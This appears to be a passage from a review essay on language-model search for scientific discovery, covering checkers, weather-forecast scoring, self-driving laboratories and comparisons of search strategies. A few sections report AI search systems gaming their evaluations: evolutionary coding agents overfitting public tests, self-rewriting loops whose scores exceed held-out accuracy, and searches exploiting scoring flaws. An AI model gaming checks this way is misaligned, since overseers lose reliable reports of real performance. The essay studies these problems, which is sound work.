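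*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made in 243 runs on NewtonBench. In 25.1% of the runs, the model made claims that its own data did not support. In 16.9% it considered too narrow a set of laws, and in 15.7% it kept a belief after recognising evidence against it. Yu, Feng and colleagues then gave the model a system that records the evidence for and against each proposed law, compares four proposals at a time, and makes the model review this record before it answers. With the same limit on experiments, the share of laws it found rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. The checker was no better, so the improvement came from how the model used the evidence.

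A missing checker therefore cannot explain most of these failures, but it does explain some in the part of SciLaws-Bench where the data are fixed and no new experiment is possible. Several weaker models there found formulas about as good as the best from leading models, but submitted worse ones because they could not tell which of their own formulas would do well on the test data. A reliable checker would have picked the better ones. None of the interactive tests let a model make the thousands of proposals that AlphaEvolve makes, so they don't show how a large search would do with the same simulator. Tests of equation discovery that give different methods equal numbers of samples provide more direct evidence about this.

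### Weather forecasts

For some continuous systems, researchers can check predictions against real-world observations. No computer can resolve all of the atmosphere's motions, but forecasters learn every day how good their forecasts were by comparing them with observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations. Although the atmosphere is also chaotic, a forecast for the next few days ends before its errors have grown too large.

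The most common score is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average of (forecast − observation)² over many places and days. Forecasters also use the *anomaly correlation*, which compares departures from the seasonal average, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting that July will be warmer than January. A perfect forecast scores 1 on this measure, and forecasters traditionally regard a score below about 0.6 as too low to be useful.

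A forecast that is certain to be wrong can have a lower average squared error than one that might be exactly right, and a search could exploit this flaw. Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely, and leave the other dry. A forecast that names one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 millimetres in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 50. A forecast of 5 millimetres for both towns is always wrong by 5 millimetres in each, so its average squared error is 25.

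A fairer score lets the forecaster submit an *ensemble*, a set of possible outcomes. For one place, the continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the observation, X and X′ are two independent draws from the ensemble, and E means the average. Lower is better. If half the ensemble has the storm over each town, the first term is 5 and the second subtracts 2.5, so the score is 2.5. The forecast of 5 millimetres everywhere scores 5, and so on average does the forecast that names one town. An honest statement of the uncertainty now wins.

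Neural networks that learn from past weather have done very well on these scores. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, had a smaller squared error than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and time ahead. Its successor GenCast produces ensembles, and in 2024 it beat the leading physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations, most of them scored by the CRPS. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs both physics-based systems in those comparisons, put its own learned model into daily service in February 2025 and a learned ensemble in July.

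The success of these networks shows that a chaotic continuous system can provide a score good enough to drive rapid progress, though it is not an example of the FunSearch method because the networks are not language models that propose programs. Decades of weather records help make this possible by letting developers score a new model on thousands of past days without waiting. Future weather also provides a held-out test that no model can have been trained on, although checking a ten-day forecast this way takes ten days.

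The records combine observations with a physics-based simulation. Forecasting centres use the simulation to fill the large gaps that instruments leave, especially over the oceans and high in the atmosphere. Developers usually train and score their models on these combined records. A learned model can therefore score better by reproducing an error in the simulation, as a solver can by reproducing an error in its reference solution. Comparing the model's output directly with measurements from weather stations and balloons guards against this where such measurements exist.

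### Laboratories that measure each candidate

A material that has never been made has no past records to check a claim against, so a *self-driving laboratory* makes the material and measures it. Software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the results guide the next choice. Ding and colleagues call this verification by physical contact, because a claim has to hold up in a physical experiment.

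In an early example without a language model, researchers at the University of Liverpool reported in 2020 that a mobile robot had searched for a better mixture for producing hydrogen from water using light. The robot varied ten ingredients and ran 688 experiments in eight days, and the best mixture was six times as active as the starting mixtures.

In a campaign that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described in February 2026, the language model GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory mixed and measured them, then sent the results back to the model. After more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds, the best recipe cost 40% less per gram of protein than the previous best and yielded 27% more protein per litre. These results are for one protein, and the recipe may not suit others.

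The propose-and-check loop is the same as in FunSearch, but the check is very different:

| Check | Speed | Noise | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set in eight dimensions | Under a second | None | A cap set of that size exists |
| Weather forecast | Quick on past weather; up to ten days on new weather | Errors and gaps in the observations | The model was accurate in that period |
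| Robot testing hydrogen mixtures | About 86 experiments a day | Repeated runs differ | The mixture produced that much hydrogen in the test |

At the robot's pace, testing the roughly one million samples that FunSearch needed would take about 32 years. A laboratory that runs hundreds of reactions in parallel is much faster, but every candidate still uses up chemicals and equipment.

Noise increases the number of measurements a laboratory needs. Suppose repeated measurements of the same recipe scatter by 5%, and one recipe is 2% better than another. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the laboratory has to measure each recipe about 50 times. As with a simulator, repetition does not remove an error that the instrument makes every time.

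### The dispute over A-Lab

The best-known disagreement about a self-driving laboratory is over how to interpret its measurements. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its targets came from computer predictions of stable compounds, and its first recipes came from software trained on the scientific literature. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. Other software compared the resulting pattern with the one expected for the target. In 2023 the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days.

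A group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop examined the products one by one and concluded in 2024 that none was a new material. They found the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. Their more basic objection was that the computer predictions assumed each element in a compound has its own fixed positions in the crystal, while in many real compounds two similar elements share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have nearly the same X-ray pattern, except that the ordered one produces some weak extra peaks. The chemists judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that others had already made.

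The A-Lab team defended its work but granted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully than its software had. The dispute was over the step that turned a pattern into the statement "this is the target compound"; nobody disputed that the robots had made real powders and measured real patterns. If the critics are right, that step produced dozens of false acceptances. Ding and colleagues conclude that success in such a laboratory depends on reliably identifying what it has made. Asking a language model to make the identification is not a safe alternative. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow's developers, who built a chemistry agent and found that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

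A-Lab's claim was harder to check than the one about the protein recipe. An instrument can measure a yield fairly directly, but calling something a "new compound" involves claiming both that its atoms are in a particular arrangement and that nobody has made it before.

### A measured result and its explanation

Even a reliable measurement may not test the explanation for a result. Suppose a language model suggests adding a certain salt to a protein recipe to protect an enzyme, and the yield rises by 20%. The recipe is better, but the salt might have raised the yield by changing the acidity instead. A checker that scores only the yield would then accept the wrong explanation along with the recipe.

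To test the explanation, researchers need an experiment for which it predicts a different result than rival explanations do. They could measure the enzyme's activity with and without the salt, or change the acidity without using the salt. These experiments might not improve the yield at all, so a search rewarded only for higher yields would not favor them.

The difference matters most when someone wants to use the result elsewhere. If the salt protects the enzyme, it should help with other proteins that depend on the same enzyme, but if it only corrected the acidity, it may do nothing in a recipe that already has the right acidity. Similarly, a learned weather model can forecast extremely well without containing any law that a physicist could apply to the atmosphere of Mars.

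Measurements sometimes cannot settle which of two explanations is right, at least for a time. Wiemann and colleagues recall that physicists had the Lorentz transformations, the formulas that relate the measurements of observers in relative motion, before Einstein showed in 1905 that they follow from a single principle about the speed of light. Hendrik Lorentz had explained the same formulas by the effects of an undetectable medium, the ether. Since both explanations led to the same formulas, confirming the formulas by experiment could not show which explanation was right. Physicists preferred Einstein's because it needed fewer assumptions and led to new physics, advantages that no automatic checker of the time could have scored.

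## Other explanations for the difference

Even if checkers are better in mathematics and computing than in continuous physics, that might not explain the difference in results, because the fields differ in other ways. Testing a mathematical candidate usually takes less computing. Its score may be a better guide to the next improvement, and language models may have learned more about the subject. Experts also choose the problems, write the prompts and decide which results to publish.

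### The cost of one evaluation

A cap set takes under a second to check, while simulating one wing can take an hour. Physics could therefore lag behind because a search can test too few candidates, even if the simulator is accurate. This explanation partly overlaps with the original argument, whose second premise requires a filter that takes little compute. But it implies a different remedy, which is faster computing rather than a clearer ground truth.

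Running time and language-model fees vary widely even among searches for algorithms. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), which looks for faster ways to fit models to data, reports about three hours and $10 in language-model fees for a typical task. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) reports four days on 16 graphics processors and about $2,500 in fees per task.

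A search can also make better use of a few compute-intensive evaluations. *Janus* (2026) describes a system for physical simulators that allows as few as 70 full simulations in a run. It evolves quick evaluators alongside the candidates and uses them to choose which candidates to simulate. On a battery problem, the evolved evaluator accounted for peak temperature and chemical ageing, which brought it closer to the real simulator's constraints. When the evaluators were not evolved, final scores on two tasks were 5–34% lower. Part of the handicap therefore comes from the computation each evaluation requires, and better screening can partly offset it.

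### Scores that guide the search

An exact checker can still give a search little guidance. One problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* asks for cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score, the number that touch, can be the same for a near miss as for an arrangement that is far from working. AlphaEvolve did better, and improved faster, with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

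The least-squares search faced the same difficulty with programs that missed the required accuracy on some tests. Giving them all a score of minus infinity would have eliminated ideas that nearly worked. The score was instead

max(f, τ) if the program passes every test
τ − g if it fails any

where f measures how well a working program performs, g measures how far a failing one falls short, and τ is a fixed threshold. Failing programs always rank below working ones, but the search can still tell which failures are closest to working.

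A lack of smoothness in the score explains some failures in mathematics, but it explains failures in physics poorly, because drag, energy and temperature all give graded scores. It is a better explanation when an improvement is smaller than the simulator's numerical error, because the score then rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the design.

An exact score can also measure only part of the goal. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes a search for *bijections*, one-to-one matchings that explain why two collections have the same size. The search used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. A program could check the counts but not whether a matching had a meaningful interpretation. When the researchers asked a language model to judge this, its scores for the same program ranged across the whole scale.

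### Gains without an exact answer

If exactness were essential, searches should fail on tasks that have no exact answer, only a graded score that takes little compute to calculate. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) tested several such tasks with ERA, the tree-search system that Brenner and colleagues later used on solar panels.

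One task was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories. The program has to remove technical differences between laboratories but keep biological ones, and nobody knows exactly which are which. A public benchmark therefore scores programs by averaging 13 imperfect measures. The team ran the searches on a separate dataset and tested the resulting programs on the benchmark's 1.7 million cells. Forty of the 87 programs beat every published method on the leaderboard, and the best beat the leading published method by 14%. Much of the best program's advantage came from combining two known methods.

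Another task was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines many teams' forecasts. However, ERA was tested retrospectively, while the other teams had to submit their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. ERA also beat a leaderboard for forecasting time series, and reached expert level on satellite images, brain activity in zebrafish and difficult integrals.

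These results show that a search can improve scientific software without an exact checker, but not that it can find laws of nature. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictive models from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes.

### What the model has already learned

A model may succeed because its training included the necessary ideas, so that the checker only has to pick out a good proposal. To test this, researchers can compare a search that uses earlier scores to guide new proposals with independent proposals from the same model. Aygün and colleagues made this comparison on a flu-forecasting task, using 128 programs for the search and 1,000 for independent sampling.

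| Model | Best of 1,000 independent programs | ERA with 128 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 |

Repeated experiments typically differed by about one point, so Claude's small improvement could be chance. Several of the other improvements are much too large to be chance. The scores come from the data that guided the search, so the advantage might be smaller on new data. On the single-cell task, independent sampling did slightly better with GPT-5 and worse with the other four models.

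Pan Li's *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) reports a less favourable result for evolution. Li tested each method on 25 equation-finding problems, with three runs per problem and 100 model calls per run, and measured its error outside the range of the training data.

| Method | Median error | Runs solved, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 0.049 | 16 |
| New proposals based on good earlier ones | 0.045 | 16 |
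| The model combines several good proposals | 0.200 | 11 |
| An ordinary program combines terms from independent proposals | 0.0000000047 | 50 |

The last method, Li's own, collects the terms from all the proposed formulas and looks for a small set that fits the data well together. Its success depends on how it chooses the terms. In a larger experiment with 717 runs, Li held the proposed terms and the data fixed and changed only the selection rule. Rules that scored each term separately solved 74–78 runs, while rules that scored whole sets solved 165–169. The data therefore contained enough information to solve about twice as many runs as the first group of rules did.

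Li repeated the comparison with evolution on bin packing, where a program can count the bins exactly. On easy lists of items, no form of evolution was significantly better than independent sampling. On harder lists, basing new programs on earlier winners still gave no significant advantage, but keeping a population of programs and recombining them beat independent sampling in seven of nine runs and tied in two. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also keep a population, so this result supports their design, although nine runs are few. Evolution's failure on continuous equations need not be due to a poor checker, since a similar failure occurred on a discrete problem with an exact count.

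Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested an agent that states a hypothesis, predicts a result, runs an experiment and compares the two. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. Seven of ten versions of the loop failed to beat the best of a set of independently sampled programs, and the full version did worse than independent sampling while costing seven to eight times as much. A minimal loop, which showed the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt, did best. Smith concludes that such agents mostly sample and remix what they learned in training. Remixing can still produce something useful, since an earlier run of the full system had produced an algorithm that scored 0.842 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.803 for a widely used tool.

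None of these studies compares, with the same checker, a field that a model's training data cover well and one that they cover badly. It is therefore possible that models do better in mathematics because they were trained on more of it. But their training data also contain a lot of physics, including standard solvers.

### Thirty search strategies

The search strategy might matter as well. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei et al., 2026) compares 30 strategies on three mathematical problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million proposals. The baseline always asks the model to improve the best program so far. The other strategies add features such as a larger archive, separate islands or a tree search. Every strategy had the same number of proposals for each combination of model and problem.

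No strategy was significantly better than the baseline across the 12 combinations. The best one usually built on the leading program but chose a random earlier program 20% of the time. Its advantage had a p-value of 0.023 before correction for the number of strategies tested and 0.678 after. The full OpenEvolve design ranked last. Some strategies helped on particular problems, and a method that started several strategies and stopped the weakest early raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75%.

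Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found much the same on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per search. They compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system. The first, independent sampling, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs, did so on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

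Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite Gupta's comparison as a reason to let the language model plan its own search. On 11 mathematical and computing tasks, their system matched or beat every earlier system that used the same model. Search strategy can therefore affect results, but these comparisons provide no evidence that the particular design of FunSearch or AlphaEvolve explains its success in mathematics.

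### Expert advice and the choice of problem

Gideoni and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they changed only the prompt. ShinkaEvolve reached a known good result in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints about packing circles in a square, and in one of three when the prompt contained little specialist knowledge.

The way people formulate a problem can matter more than the search. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482 on the same budget. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the search had.

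Expert help is available in physics too, so it explains the difference between the fields only if it is more useful in mathematics or if experts in mathematics chose more suitable problems. They probably did choose more suitable problems. Most of the problems in the AlphaEvolve study require a construction with a good numerical score, which is what the system was designed to find, so its success rate on them is weak evidence about mathematics as a whole. The effect of problem choice is also hard to separate from the original argument, because a good checker is one reason for choosing a problem.

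### Selective reporting

If each run of a search has a one in ten chance of reaching a record, the best of ten runs will reach it about 65% of the time. A paper that reports only the best run makes the method look much more reliable than it is. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that a few lucky runs can produce the top scores and hide the typical trend, and that on some tasks the leading strategy changes with the budget.

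Reporting only the search's own score can also mislead. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems. On programming contests, they rescored the best programs with private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the problems scored. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

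Selective reporting could explain the difference between fields only if it were worse in mathematics and computing, and there is no good evidence that it is. The 67-problem study reports its failures, and McGreivy and Hakim found signs of heavy selection in papers on fluid simulation. Selection does have different consequences, since a valid cap set remains valid even if it came from the only successful run in a thousand, while the best simulated wing from a thousand runs may have scored well because of a flaw in the simulator.

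### An experiment that varies only the checker

A direct test would keep the model, the problem and the number of proposals the same and change only the checker. For example, researchers could search for a wing shape with coarse, medium and fine simulations, then test the best shape from each search with the fine simulation. In separate runs, they could add random noise, or limit the computing time instead of the number of proposals. They could also weaken an exact mathematical checker by making it test a condition at only a few points. If weakening the checker made mathematics as difficult as physics, that would be strong evidence for the original argument.

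Xiaomeng Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, comes closest. Each program has a true score, its average over 200 fixed test cases, but the search compares an old and a new program on only m of them, chosen at random. It keeps the new program if it does better. If the new program is worse by an average of d, and the difference between the two varies from case to case with standard deviation τ, the chance of accepting it by mistake is roughly

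Φ(−d√m / τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a program that is worse by 0.2τ, this is 42% with one test case and about 5% with 64.

Li did six runs of 150 steps with each sample size. The table shows the average true scores for Claude Haiku 5.5 with a neutral instruction, where higher scores are better.

| Test cases per comparison | Bin packing | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|
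| Starting program | 0.9430 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.9500 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.9512 | 0.992 |
| 16 | 0.9533 | 1.012 |
| 64 | 0.9541 | 1.068 |

In bin packing, the noisiest checker produced 63% as much improvement as the most accurate one. In the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find a short route through a set of cities, noise determined whether the program improved at all. Most of the model's changes made the program worse, and the noisiest checker accepted so many of them that the program ended up worse than it started. Across all seven combinations of task, model and instruction, accuracy generally helped, although Li's theory did not reliably predict by how much. The number of proposals was the same for each sample size, but comparing programs on 64 cases takes 64 times as much testing as comparing them on one.

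Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, varied the sample size in a different kind of search, in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13–20 percentage points. With 256, the gap was 1–5 points. The larger sample thus made the checker's scores more trustworthy on both benchmarks, but it led to better instructions on only one.

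Both studies varied random noise, not an error that a simulator repeats every time. Lei and colleagues varied the accuracy of the simulation they used to design wings, but did not use a language model to propose the shapes. No published experiment appears to vary simulation accuracy while a language model proposes the designs and everything else is held fixed.

*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) compared eight agents that had to pass certain checks with eight that did not. All eight checked agents recalculated their main results from saved data, while only one unchecked agent did. The checks did not detectably improve the conclusions, but 15 of the 16 agents named the same entry, so the experiment had almost no chance of detecting an improvement. The unchecked agents explored somewhat more, which suggests that checks can use up effort that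 would otherwise go into new ideas.

### Trust, search and discovery

The original argument conflates three claims about checkers: that they are necessary for trusting a result, that they help a search, and that they are sufficient for discovery.

The claim about trust is largely right, provided that "checker" includes checks by people and tests made after the search. Mathematicians checked the four-dimensional Kakeya construction by hand, and Lean checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof after the agents had found it. The score that guided a search is not enough to trust a result if the score is noisy or open to exploits. *EvoRank* (2026), a study of programs that rank search results, recommends measuring the noise before starting and using a held-out test to decide which gains are real.

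Checkers also help a search, but they only need to be accurate enough to distinguish the improvements the model actually proposes from its mistakes. It is less certain how much a model gains from seeing the scores of earlier attempts. Feedback more than tripled the acceptance rate in the experiment by de Curtò and de Zarzà, and it helped most models in ERA's tests, but it made little difference in Pan Li's equation search.

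An automatic checker is not sufficient for discovery. On the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested found arrangements of 402 to 438 spheres, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge, but a program can verify an arrangement equally well whichever system proposes it. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap between models on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that no three form a very small triangle. With the baseline strategy, the best of five runs averaged 24.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 91.3% for one with 20 billion, although the smaller model made five times as many proposals.
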